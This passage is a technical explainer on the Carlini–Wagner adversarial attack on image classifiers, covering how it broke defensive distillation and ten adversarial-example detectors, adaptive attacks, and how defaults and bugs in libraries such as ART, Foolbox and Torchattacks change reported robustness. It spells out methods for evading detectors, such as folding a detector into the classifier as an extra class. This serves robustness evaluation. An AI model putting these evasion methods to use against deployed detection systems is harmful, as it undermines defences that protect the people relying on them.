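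JSMA can also break defensive distillation after three small modifications, the most important of which is dividing the logits by T. Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed this in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, a few weeks before they published the CW attack. On MNIST, the modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images against a distilled network and changed 36 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels against an ordinary network. The CW attack needs no such modification because its loss avoids the softmax and its search for c adapts to the scale of the logits.

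### Distances on ordinary and distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner's three new attacks, for L0, L2 and L-infinity distance, each succeeded on 100% of images against the distilled networks. The attacks had no limit on perturbation size, so only the distance between the original and altered images shows how much protection distillation still gave. The table gives the mean L2 distances from their L2 attack.

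| Target class | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1.36 | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Random | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Hardest | 2.60 | 2.9 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds only marginal value. That conclusion fits the MNIST results, where the distances grew by 12% to 25%, better than the CIFAR-10 results, where they roughly doubled. Even so, the mean distance to the easiest target on the distilled CIFAR-10 network is 0.36, below the limit of 0.5 that RobustBench uses.

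In a second experiment, Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA succeeded less often as the temperature rose, which matched the results originally reported for the defence. But the mean distance found by the CW attack had a correlation of only −0.05 with temperature. Raising the temperature had made JSMA fail more often without moving the adversarial examples further away.

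They also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. They attacked an ordinary MNIST network with a high confidence κ and tried the resulting images on a distilled one. At κ = 40, practically all of the images transferred, meaning they fooled the distilled network too. κ = 20 was enough for transfer between two ordinary networks.

*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), by the researchers who proposed the defence, concedes that newer attacks could evade it and proposes a variant. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, lists distillation as an example of gradient masking.

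### The comparison with DeepFool

Carlini and Wagner also had to show that their attack found short distances on ordinary networks. The strongest L2 attack they compared it with was DeepFool, an untargeted attack that treats the network as if it were linear. It computes the shortest step to a class boundary under that assumption, takes the step and repeats the calculation until the prediction changes. The mean distances were:

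| Dataset | CW attack, easiest target | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.91 |

An evaluator who relied on DeepFool would have estimated the distance needed to fool the CIFAR-10 network at five times what the CW attack needed. However, the two attacks used very different amounts of computation. DeepFool stops at the first misclassified image it reaches. The CW figures for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are the smallest distances from nine targeted attacks per image, and those for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, are the smallest from 100. Carlini and Wagner say their attack is 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier L2 attacks. They also wrote their own version of DeepFool for the comparison. The table therefore shows how much the older attacks overestimated the distance needed, but it can't show which method is better for the same computing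 time.

Based on these results, Carlini and Wagner asked that their attacks be "used as a benchmark in future defense attempts". They recommended two tests for any new defence. The first is to run a powerful attack directly on the protected model, starting with L2 distance, because they expected a defence that stopped their L2 attack to stop their other two as well. The second is to show that high-confidence adversarial examples from an unprotected model don't transfer to the protected one. They presented this as a minimum, writing that designers should "at least check whether it can resist our attacks".

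### Ten detectors

Many researchers then turned from classifying adversarial examples correctly to detecting and rejecting them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers. They first ran the CW attack against the classifier alone, as an attacker unaware of the detector would, and then adapted the attack to each detector. The table shows four of the ten methods. Its last column gives the mean L2 distance without and with the defence.

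| Detector | Simple attacks (FGSM, JSMA) | CW attack, unaware of the detector | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class, MNIST | nearly all detected | 98.5% detected | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Second network reading inner layers, CIFAR-10 | 99% detected | 81% detected, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Disagreement under random dropout, MNIST | 96% detected, under 1% false alarms | 75% detected | 2.05 → 3.68 |
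| Blurring the image first, MNIST | FGSM examples removed | 80% removed | no increase |

The second row shows most clearly why a stronger standard attack is needed. The detector looks excellent on the simple attacks, catching 99% of them, but against the stronger attack it flags 28% of ordinary images and still misses a fifth of the adversarial ones, which makes it of little use. By Carlini and Wagner's count, the unaware CW attack alone showed that six of the ten methods were much weaker than their designers had believed.

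For the defences in the first and last rows, an evaluator who had stopped after the unaware CW attack would have reported 98.5% detection or 80% removal, even though an informed attacker could bypass these defences with little or no extra distance.

To attack detectors that use a second network, Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as one more class and gave it a logit equal to the classifier's highest logit times (1 + D), where D is positive if the detector flags the input. If the highest logit is 5, a D of 0.5 gives the extra class a logit of 7.5, so the combined model predicts "adversarial", while a D of −0.5 gives it 2.5, so the classifier's original prediction stands. They could then run the CW attack on this combined model without changing the algorithm, and every successful attack fooled both the classifier and the detector.

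The same trick failed against the dropout detector, which switches off random parts of the network and checks whether the predictions agree. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. It measures disagreement using probabilities, so again no value of c worked well in the search. Carlini and Wagner replaced the combined model with a sum of logit losses over many copies of the network, each with random parts switched off, and this version succeeded 98% of the time. The detector still made the attack harder, especially on CIFAR-10, where they estimated that the required distance grew nearly fivefold. They considered it the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

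### Why evaluators adopted it

By 2020, running the CW attack had become routine. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences, at least four of which had already been tested against the attack by their designers. Several properties of the attack help to explain why it was so widely used.

The Carlini and Wagner L2 attack found adversarial examples closer to the original inputs than the alternatives of 2016 did, so it gave tighter estimates of robustness. This advantage depends on the complete method, including the search for c and the long optimisation, and it shrinks if an evaluator cuts either short.

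The logit loss is also useful apart from the rest of the attack. It made the older attack on distilled networks work again, and Tramèr and colleagues used it in a fixed-budget attack on an ensemble, a group of networks that vote on the answer. The ensemble's designers had reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity bound of 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to below 20% by removing some numerically unstable operations and replacing cross-entropy with the logit loss. They then reduced it to below 5% by running the attack repeatedly against each wrong class.

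Convenience also helped the attack become a reference point. Carlini and Wagner published the code for the attack and for training their models. The attack code could process hundreds of images at once on a graphics processor, which made it 10 to 100 times faster. By contrast, no code was available for seven of the ten detectors, even on request, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild those defences. CleverHans and other attack libraries then added their own versions of the CW attack, so evaluators no longer had to write one.

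The attack had also broken defences that withstood other attacks. In their 2017 recommendations, Carlini and Wagner name it as an example of the strong iterative attacks that a defence should be tested against. But many of these results came from adapted versions, so an evaluator who runs the library version unchanged isn't repeating the attacks that broke the ten detectors.

### When passing the test misleads

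Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of new defences whose designers tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still circumvented all thirteen defences in their study, which they had chosen from leading machine learning conferences. The designers of twelve of the defences replied and confirmed the results. The original evaluations had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

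One of the thirteen, "The Odds are Odd", shows how the CW attack in particular can mislead. The paper's detector adds random noise to an input and measures how much the logits change. It relies on the assumption that noise changes the logits of an adversarial example much more than those of an ordinary image.

The CW attack produces the kind of example that the detector is built to find. Suppose that "cat" leads by 5 logits on an ordinary cat picture, and that noise reduces the lead to 4.8, a shift of 0.2. On a CW example made from another picture, the wrong class might lead by only 0.1, because the attack stops as soon as it has crossed the boundary. Noise easily reverses such a small lead. If the correct class then leads by 2, the shift is 2.1, which is large enough for the detector to flag the example. Searching for the smallest distance therefore makes the attack's examples easy to detect,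 even though it also makes the attack a good measure of an undefended classifier.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps within a fixed bound, fails in the opposite way. It keeps increasing the wrong class's lead, so the model classifies its examples with unusually high confidence, which the detector can also flag. The detector's designers had reported detecting 71.4% of attacks at an L-infinity bound of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

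Tramèr and colleagues aimed between the two. They picked an ordinary image from another class and changed the input until its logits matched that image's logits. All the examples fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of them. When they also averaged over the random noise during the search, the detector caught none. Against a similar detector, they found a highly confident adversarial example and then moved it back towards the original image until it passed both of the detector's checks. This reduced the defence's accuracy to less than 1%.

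Tramèr and colleagues conclude from such cases that, for any fixed attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust, so they recommend treating existing attacks as a sanity check. Newer standard attacks have the same weakness. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026), a CIFAR-10 defence that adds a dummy class for attacked images scores 58.61% under AutoAttack at an L-infinity bound of 8/255, but 29.52% under an attack that targets the true class and the dummy class together.

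### What "CW" means in recent papers

The attack is still common in new work. *Testing the limits* (Zarras, Kollarou and colleagues, 2025) uses it as one of four attacks to compare five networks, and *AdvScan* (2026) lists it, FGSM and PGD as three common ways to generate adversarial examples. But papers now use the label "CW" for quite different tests.

Some papers use the original method and report distances. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) gives the mean L2 distance at κ = 0 and shows accuracy curves only for the two fixed-budget attacks, FGSM and PGD. This avoids reporting accuracy without a distance bound, though a mean can still mislead if the attack fails on some images.

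Other papers use only the attack's loss function. In *CARD* (2026), "CW-20" is a 20-step fixed-budget attack that uses the CW logit loss within an L-infinity bound of 8/255. One baseline network scores 51.53% under 20-step PGD, 50.57% under CW-20 and 48.04% under AutoAttack. These numbers are comparable with each other, but they don't measure the smallest L2 change that would fool the network. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) also lists "C&W" under an L-infinity limit while citing the original paper. Readers who see a CW column in a table of robust accuracies should therefore check which distance and bound it uses.

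Detector papers mostly use the attack as a source of adversarial examples, and it still exposes weaknesses that simpler attacks miss. The detector in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) relies on an image model that is sensitive to added noise. It does worse on CW and DeepFool examples than on those from FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack. CW and DeepFool perturbations tend to follow the edges in a picture, whereas those from the other three look more like random noise. In *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026), a new detector matches or beats older ones on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10 but falls behind an established method on CW examples from CIFAR-100.

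The settings vary as well. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) runs the CW attack for 40 steps, while Carlini and Wagner used 10,000 iterations per search step when they compared loss functions. A short run may still produce adversarial examples, but they are likely to be further from the original images, which may make them easier or harder to detect than the closest ones.

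Most of these detector tests also correspond to the weakest attacker in Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study, who doesn't know that a detector exists. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) goes further. It trains a detector on PGD examples, tests it on CW examples and three other kinds not used in training, and separately tests it against an attack designed to evade it.

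## The attack in IBM's toolbox and in other libraries

Several libraries include the CW attack. One of the best known is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a Python library for attacking, testing and defending machine learning models. IBM published early releases on the Python package index as the "IBM Adversarial machine learning toolbox" and later handed the project to LF AI & Data, a foundation within the Linux Foundation. In June 2026, OpenTrain's *adversarial robustness toolbox v1 0 0* listed about 6,000 GitHub stars for the library and dated its last code change to 12 December 2025.

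Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) give the mathematical description in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.2.2*, a paper written mostly at IBM Research. Their later revision, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, explains the CW attack step by step.

ART works with models from TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and several other frameworks. The user wraps the model in a classifier object, which provides the same few functions for getting predictions and gradients whatever the framework. The attack calls only these functions, so a single version can work with every framework. Because it needs gradients, it cannot be used on models such as decision trees.

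The way the user wraps the model can affect the measured distance. Many models expect normalised inputs, with a mean subtracted from each pixel value and the result divided by a standard deviation. If the user gives the mean and standard deviation to the wrapper, it normalises each image and the attack works on ordinary pixel values. If the user normalises the images beforehand, the attack measures distance in normalised units. With a standard deviation of 0.25, an L2 distance of 0.5 in pixel values is then reported as 2.

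The user also has to make sure that the wrapped model returns logits. Nicolae and colleagues define the attack's loss in terms of logits. If the model ends in softmax, the loss instead measures the gap between probabilities, which is a much weaker objective.

### ART's version of the algorithm

ART's class for the CW attack is `CarliniL2Method`. It minimises the same objective as Carlini's code.

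ART also keeps the change of variables. It rescales the pixel values so that they run from 0 to 1, using the range that the user gave the wrapper, and then computes:

w = arctanh(γ · (2x − 1)), with γ = 0.999999

The smoothing constant γ stops black and white pixels from starting at infinity. ART's γ and its upper limit for c, written as 10e10, differ slightly from the values in Carlini's code, although Nicolae and colleagues say they are the ones Carlini and Wagner used. On the same scale, Carlini's code multiplies the values by 0.9999995, and its upper limit is 1e10, a tenth of ART's. Neither difference should matter in practice.

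The search over c differs more. ART doubles c after each failure until the first success, while Carlini's code multiplies it by ten. Both then narrow the range in the same way.

The earlier linear example, which needs a c of at least 0.5, shows how much slower doubling is. If every search step finds the minimum of its objective, ART starts from its default of 0.01 and first succeeds at 0.64, in its seventh step. Carlini's code starts from the same value and succeeds in its third.

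Doubling also limits how large c can become. If the first nine search steps fail, ART's tenth and last step uses c = 0.01 × 2⁹ = 5.12. Carlini's code starts lower, at 0.001, but can reach 100,000 in its ninth step. Rony and colleagues recorded final values of c as high as 32 on MNIST, and adversarially trained models often needed the higher values. ART's default search can therefore end before c is large enough, most likely on adversarially trained models.

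ART's developers note that the first guess for c matters little when the number of search steps is large. It still matters with doubling and ten steps, where starting from 0.1 instead of 0.01 raises the highest possible c from 5.12 to 51.2.

### Line search in place of Adam

*art.attacks.evasion*, the documentation page for these attacks in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), lists line search as a major difference from the original code. Carlini's code takes one Adam step per iteration and accepts the result. ART uses plain gradient descent, but in each iteration it tries several step lengths along the gradient.

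The learning rate sets the first step length, which ART multiplies by the gradient. If the step doesn't lower the objective, ART halves the length and tries again. If it does, ART can double the length as long as the objective keeps falling. The defaults allow five halvings and five doublings, so with a learning rate of 0.01, one iteration can reach step lengths from about 0.0003 to 0.32.

Line search makes more progress per gradient because it can take a long step in a direction where the objective keeps falling. It also avoids steps that overshoot and make the objective worse. But it lacks two useful properties of Adam.

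Adam largely cancels the size of the gradient, so its steps are about as long for a small c as for a large one. In plain gradient descent, a smaller gradient means a shorter step. At the original image the distance term has zero gradient, so the whole gradient comes from the misclassification term and is proportional to c. The first trial step at c = 0.01 is therefore a hundredth as long as at c = 1. Five doublings can lengthen it by a factor of 32, which is less than the factor of 100 needed to make up the difference.

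Adam also scales the step for each pixel's variable separately, whereas line search multiplies the steps for all pixels by the same number. This matters because the tanh function makes dark and bright pixels respond slowly to changes in w. If s is the slope of a pixel's value with respect to w, the gradient for w contains a factor of s, and converting the change in w into a change in the pixel's value multiplies it by s again. With line search, the pixel therefore moves in proportion to s².

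For a middle grey pixel, s is 0.5, and for a pixel value of 0.1 it is 0.18. Given the same gradient in the original pixel scale, the darker pixel moves about 13% as far as the grey one. For a black pixel, s is about 10⁻⁶ at ART's starting point, so the pixel moves about 4 × 10⁻¹² times as far as the grey one. ART doesn't allow enough doublings to make up for that.

This should have a limited effect on photographs, where few values are exactly black or white. On MNIST, most pixels are completely black, so ART's attack can hardly change the background and must mainly alter the grey edges of the strokes. Its distances on MNIST should therefore be larger than those from Carlini's code, even with many more iterations.

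### What ART returns

When no search step succeeds, Carlini's code returns a uniform grey picture, but ART returns the original image, so the measured distance is zero apart from rounding. A script that only measures distances would count this failed attack as a success at every perturbation bound. The evaluator has to run the model on the returned images and assign an infinite distance to those it still classifies correctly.

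In untargeted mode the user can leave out the labels, and ART then moves each image away from the class the model predicts. Nicolae and colleagues recommend this so that the true labels can't leak into the adversarial examples. However, if the model already misclassifies an image, the attack may change the prediction to the correct class. The image then counts as correctly classified if the evaluator measures accuracy on everything the attack returns. For a model with 90% accuracy on unchanged images, up to ten percentage points of its accuracy under attack could come from such images. Attacking only the images the model classifies correctly avoids the problem.

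### A hundred updates or ninety thousand

The table compares ART's current defaults with those in Carlini's code.

| Setting | Name in ART | ART | Carlini's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search steps | `binary_search_steps` | 10 | 9 |
| Iterations per search step | `max_iter` | 10 | 10,000 |
| Learning rate | `learning_rate` | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| First guess for c | `initial_const` | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Change in c before the first success | fixed | × 2 | × 10 |
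| Halvings per iteration | `max_halving` | up to 5 | none |
| Doublings per iteration | `max_doubling` | up to 5 | none |
| Confidence κ | `confidence` | 0 | 0 |
| Mode | `targeted` | untargeted | targeted |
| Batch size | `batch_size` | 1 | 1 |

The number of iterations differs most. ART makes at most 10 × 10 = 100 gradient updates per image, while Carlini's code makes up to 9 × 10,000 = 90,000, or 900 times as many.

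The two counts aren't directly comparable, because each trial step in ART's line search needs an extra evaluation of the model. Each iteration allows at most five halvings and five doublings, so 100 iterations add at most about 1,000 evaluations. Each evaluation takes less computation than one of Carlini's updates, since it needs only the model's output, not a gradient. Even if every evaluation counted as a full update, ART's total would be about 1,100, little more than 1% of Carlini's 90,000.

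The 90,000 is also a maximum, because the early abort option can end a search step sooner. Users of the original code often choose smaller numbers. The example script in Carlini's repository, *test attack*, sets 1,000 iterations per search step, which gives up to 9,000 updates. It attacks nine copies of the same digit at a time, one for each wrong class. Carlini describes each setting as a trade-off between the attack's strength and its speed.

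Nicolae and colleagues give no reason for choosing ten iterations. They may have expected line search to compensate, since it uses each gradient more fully. ART's version of the elastic net attack, which adds an L1 term to the CW objective, has a higher default of 9 search steps of 100 iterations each, or 900 updates.

In his notes on the original code's settings, Carlini warns that too few iterations "will require a large learning rate and will produce poor results". The documentation for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) omits this warning and describes `max_iter` only as the maximum number of iterations. It repeats the original recommendation that the attack "should be used among the primary attacks to evaluate potential defences", but that recommendation is based on results from much longer runs than ART's default.

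ART's short runs also appear in published work. *A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning* (2024) lists 10 search steps, 10 iterations and a first c of 0.01 as the attack's defaults, and compares them with a second set that has 20 search steps and a first c of 0.1. The second set doubles the number of updates to 200 and raises the highest possible c to more than 50,000, but each search step still runs for only 10 iterations.

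The defaults can also enter an evaluation indirectly. ART's universal perturbation attack searches for one change that fools the model on many images, and it can use the CW attack to find changes for individual images. In version 1.0.0, the CW attack then runs with its defaults unless the user sets its parameters.

### The defaults elsewhere

Most other libraries keep the search over c but use different settings. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* calls the CleverHans version a modified binary search. Users can set the confidence, the learning rate, the initial c, the number of search steps and the number of iterations per step.

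CleverHans's version history is another reason to record which release an evaluator used. According to release notes collected by Safety CLI, the developers made the attack interfaces use logits and probabilities consistently after version 2.1.0. They later moved the library from TensorFlow 1 to TensorFlow 2, PyTorch and JAX, and wrote new implementations of the attacks for each. A result attributed to "CleverHans" may therefore come from any of several separately written programs.

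Foolbox, another Python attack library, has increased its defaults. *Gradient-based attacks*, its documentation for version 2.3.0, gives 5 search steps of 1,000 iterations. By version 3.0.2, the defaults were 9 search steps of 10,000 iterations, the same as in Carlini's code, and the current version still uses them.

MindArmour, a security library for the MindSpore framework, has the same main settings as the older Foolbox, as MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* shows. ARES, another robustness library, uses 4 search steps of 200 iterations with a learning rate of 0.2, twenty times the rate in Carlini's code. With such a large learning rate, the search covers distance quickly but has more difficulty settling close to the boundary.

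Torchattacks, a library for PyTorch, doesn't search over c. The developers left the search out because it takes too long, according to a note in the source code. The user chooses one value of c, and the attack runs once. Snyk's *How to use torchattacks* reproduces an older version of the code with different defaults.

The table lists the defaults in order of the largest number of gradient updates per image.

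| Implementation | Search steps | Iterations per step | Most updates | Learning rate | First c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini's code | 9 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Foolbox, 3.0.2 and current | 9 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Foolbox, 2.3.0 | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| MindArmour (MindSpore) | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Torchattacks, older code (Snyk) | no search | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001, fixed |
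| ARES | 4 | 200 | 800 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 10 | 10 | 100, plus line search | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Torchattacks, current | no search | 50 | 50 | 0.01 | 1, fixed |

The attack's strength depends on c as well as the number of updates. The older Torchattacks code made twenty times as many updates as the current version, but with c fixed at 0.0001. In the linear example, where the boundary lies at a distance of 0.5, the search with this c settles at a distance of 0.0001, however long it runs.

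The Torchattacks developers evidently noticed the problem. The current code still includes a warning that the default c rarely produces adversarial images, and it advises trying a higher value, "like 1". The warning fits the old default of 0.0001 but no longer makes sense now that the default is 1. Evaluators who ran the older version without changing c may have mistaken the attack's failure for robustness.

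Two libraries with the same numerical settings can also stop at different times. In Foolbox 2.3.0, early abort ends a search step when the loss hasn't fallen for a tenth of the allowed iterations, while MindArmour checks after every twentieth of the allowed iterations. The current Foolbox documentation describes a different rule, which ends a search step as soon as it finds an adversarial example. That would stop the attack just when the distance term could start pulling the image back towards the original. An evaluator can prevent this by setting `abort_early` to false.

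### What Torchattacks leaves out

Fixing c at 1 is reasonable for some models, such as Carlini and Wagner's MNIST network, but 1 can be too small for others. If the correct class leads by 4 logits and the gradient of the gap has length 2, c must be at least 2 × 4 / 2² = 2 under the linear model. With c = 1, the search stops halfway to the boundary, and more iterations don't help.

A run of 50 iterations also limits how much pixel values can change. At this learning rate, Adam changes w by at most about 0.01 per iteration, or about 0.5 in total. This can raise a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to about 0.73, which is far more than most attacks on photographs need, but a dark pixel can rise only from 0.01 to about 0.027.

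Torchattacks can't change completely black or white pixels. Unlike ART and Carlini's code, it doesn't shrink the pixel values before taking the arctanh, so a black pixel starts at minus infinity and a white one at plus infinity. A finite step can't change an infinite value, and the slope there is zero anyway. On MNIST, the attack therefore can't alter the black background, whatever values the user chooses for c and the number of iterations.

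The code also miscalculates the logit gap for some models. To find the highest logit among the wrong classes, it replaces the correct class's logit with 0 and takes the maximum. If all the wrong classes have negative logits, the result is 0, which is too high. The code finds the correct class's logit by replacing all the others with 0 and taking the maximum, so a negative logit becomes 0.

Suppose the logits are −1 for "cat", −3 for "dog" and −4 for "ship", and "cat" is correct. "Cat" leads "dog" by 2, but the code computes a gap of 0 − 0 = 0. The misclassification term then has no gradient, so nothing pushes the image towards the boundary.

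This is a particular risk with PyTorch models that end in a log-softmax layer, which returns the logarithms of the probabilities. Log-probabilities are never positive, so the computed gap is always 0 and the attack gets no guidance on any image. Even a model with no robustness could then appear to keep nearly all its accuracy. Carlini's code avoids the error by subtracting 10,000 from the logit of the class it excludes. With that formula, log-softmax outputs are harmless, because the differences between log-probabilities are the same as those between logits.

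Torchattacks also bases its stopping test on the loss summed over the whole batch, so the other images in the batch can affect when an image's search ends.

### Defaults that changed between versions

The change in Foolbox multiplied the maximum number of updates by 18, doubled the learning rate and cut the initial c to a tenth of its earlier value. Two papers that both report "the CW attack from Foolbox with default settings" may therefore be based on very different searches. Foolbox also raised the default number of steps for DDN, the L2 attack by Rony and colleagues that controls distance separately, from 10 in version 3.0.2 to 100 in the current version.

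ART's default numbers of search steps and iterations, learning rate and first c are the same in the version 1.0.0 paper and the current documentation. But the default batch size changed from 128 to 1, and the attack changed from targeted to untargeted by default.

The change in default from targeted to untargeted can silently break an old script. ART treats the user's labels as the classes to aim for in targeted mode and as the classes to move away from in untargeted mode. If a script relies on the old default and passes a wrong class as the target, the current version tries to move the image away from that class. The model already assigns the image to a different class, so the attack counts as a success at distance zero and returns the original image.

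The opposite mistake has the same effect. If a script written for the current version passes the true labels to the old one, the attack aims for the class that the model already predicts, so the images come back unchanged and the model keeps its full accuracy. Setting `targeted` explicitly prevents both mistakes.

ART's L-infinity version changed even more under the same class name, `CarliniLInfMethod`. In the paper on version 1.0.0, Nicolae and colleagues describe it as a fixed-budget attack with a default perturbation bound of 0.3 and note that it differs from Carlini and Wagner's method. The current version has no setting for this bound. It gradually reduces the largest allowed change to find a small perturbation.

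"CW with default settings" therefore refers to different attacks in different libraries, and sometimes in different versions of the same library. Suppose the attack succeeds on an image only when c is at least 32, the highest value that Rony and colleagues recorded. Carlini's code would try c = 100 in its sixth search step, while ART's default search would end at 5.12 and Torchattacks would stay at 1. If the image behaves like the linear example, only Carlini's code finds the adversarial example, and the image counts as robust in the other two.

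## How iterations, step size and the search over c change the reported accuracy

Poor settings can raise a model's reported accuracy by causing the attack to find no adversarial example, or to find one that is farther from the original input than necessary. The attack's success rate reflects only the first error.

The table shows how each setting can cause these errors. Its last column separates effects that researchers have measured from those inferred only from the algorithm.

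| Setting | Poor value | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations | too few | failures and long distances | measured |
| Learning rate | too low | same as too few iterations | follows from the algorithm |
| Learning rate | too high | long distances | follows from the algorithm |
| First c | too low for the number of search steps | failures | measured for a fixed c |
| First c | too high for the number of search steps | long distances | measured for a fixed c |
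| Search steps | too few | failures or long distances | measured only together with iterations |
| Confidence κ | above 0 | longer distances | follows from the algorithm |
| Early abort | stops before the loss starts to fall | failures | follows from the algorithm |

### How far a pixel can move

Carlini's code uses Adam with a learning rate of 0.01, so each iteration changes a pixel's variable w by at most about 0.01, and ten iterations change it by at most about 0.1. A mid-grey pixel starts at w = 0, and moving w to 0.1 raises its value from 0.5 to 0.55.

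A black pixel has to move much further. With ART's smoothing constant, it starts at w ≈ −7.25, so Adam would need about 725 iterations to bring it to mid-grey. With Carlini's own constant, it starts at −7.6 and would need about 760. The table gives the highest value each pixel can reach if every iteration moves w by the full 0.01.

| Iterations | From mid-grey (0.5) | From dark grey (0.1) | From black |
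|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.12 | below 0.00001 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.45 | below 0.00001 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 725 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The counts for black pixels are rough because Adam's steps can be shorter or longer than the learning rate. At first, the gradient can be so small that Adam's constant of 10⁻⁸ shortens the steps. For example, if a black pixel changes the logit gap by 0.1 per unit of brightness and c is 0.01, its first step is less than a tenth of the learning rate. Once the pixel starts to brighten, its gradient grows quickly, and the steps can exceed the learning rate. Even with these variations, black pixels are still black after 100 iterations.

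On photographs, by contrast, the first step can be too large. In its first iteration, Adam moves every variable by almost exactly the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size unless it is close to 10⁻⁸. This changes each mid-grey value by 0.005. If every value is mid-grey, the total L2 distance is 0.28 for a CIFAR-10 picture (3,072 values) and 2.6 for an ImageNet picture at 299 by 299 pixels (268,203 values). If the values are spread evenly from black to white, the distances are still 0.20 and 1.9.

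These first jumps are longer than the whole change needed to make an ordinary network misclassify an image. In 2018 experiments, Rony and colleagues found mean distances of 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.47 on ImageNet with long untargeted runs. On photographs, the attack therefore uses most of its iterations to shorten an initial change that was too large. If it stops early, it may well have found an adversarial example for every image, but the distances will be too long.

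### Accuracy as the iterations increase

Carlini and Wagner report that, on networks without a defence, Adam came within 95% of the optimum in 1,000 iterations in 92% of cases. They still ran 10,000 iterations per search step "for completeness".

The shortfall can be far larger on defended networks. In *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks*, Qian and Wegman (2018) ran Carlini's attack code in untargeted mode with up to a million iterations to compare ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks from Madry and colleagues, and their own L2-nonexpansive networks. In a nonexpansive network, changing the input by a given L2 distance changes the output by at most that distance. The table shows accuracy at a bound of 3 for MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10.

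| Iterations | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, adversarially trained | MNIST, nonexpansive | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10, nonexpansive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.1% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 87.1% | 79.2% |
| 100 | 70.2% | 91.7% | 77.6% | 13.9% | 10.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 51.5% | 20.3% | 9.4% | 10.1% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 16.0% | 20.1% | 9.0% | 10.1% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 9.8% | 20.1% | – | 10.1% |
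| 1,000,000 | 0% | 7.6% | 20.1% | – | – |

The counts are probably per search step, as they are in Carlini's code.

The ordinary MNIST network, which has no defence, keeps 70.2% accuracy against 100 iterations but almost none against 1,000. If Qian and Wegman left the learning rate at 0.01, the pixel arithmetic may explain the drop, because the black background of a digit could hardly change in 100 iterations but could change freely in 1,000. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network, whose pictures have few black pixels, was already at 0% after 100 iterations.

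The number of iterations also changes which defence looks better. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network leads the nonexpansive one by 14 points at 100 iterations, but trails it by 4 points at 10,000 and by 12.5 at a million. The ranking also reverses on CIFAR-10, though the differences there are small.

Even 10,000 iterations can be too few. The adversarially trained MNIST network's accuracy fell from 16.0% at 10,000 iterations to 7.6% at a million, so more than half of the accuracy measured at 10,000 was there only because the attack had not run long enough. For one image of a zero, the distance fell from 4.4 after 1,000 iterations to 2.1 after 10,000, so at a bound of 3 the image counts as robust only in the shorter run.

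Qian and Wegman suspect that adversarial training alone gives little real protection at these distances and mainly makes adversarial examples harder to find. The bounds are unusually large, and Madry and colleagues had trained both networks against L-infinity changes, so the result doesn't show how networks trained for a smaller L2 bound would behave. On CIFAR-10, ten runs of 1,000 iterations gave an accuracy of 8.7%, slightly lower than the 9.0% from a single run of 10,000, which also suggests that some adversarial examples exist but are hard to find.

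The accuracy of the nonexpansive networks stopped falling. Qian and Wegman attribute this to a guarantee that no change smaller than half the gap between the two highest outputs can alter the prediction. But that gap averages 2.8 on the MNIST network, so the guaranteed distance averages only 1.4, less than half the bound of 3. The guarantee alone therefore can't establish the 20.1% figure. The flat column shows that more iterations of this attack no longer lower the accuracy, but a different attack still could.

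### Ten iterations with ART's line search

The Adam arithmetic doesn't carry over to ART, whose line search takes steps that depend on c and on how dark the pixels are.

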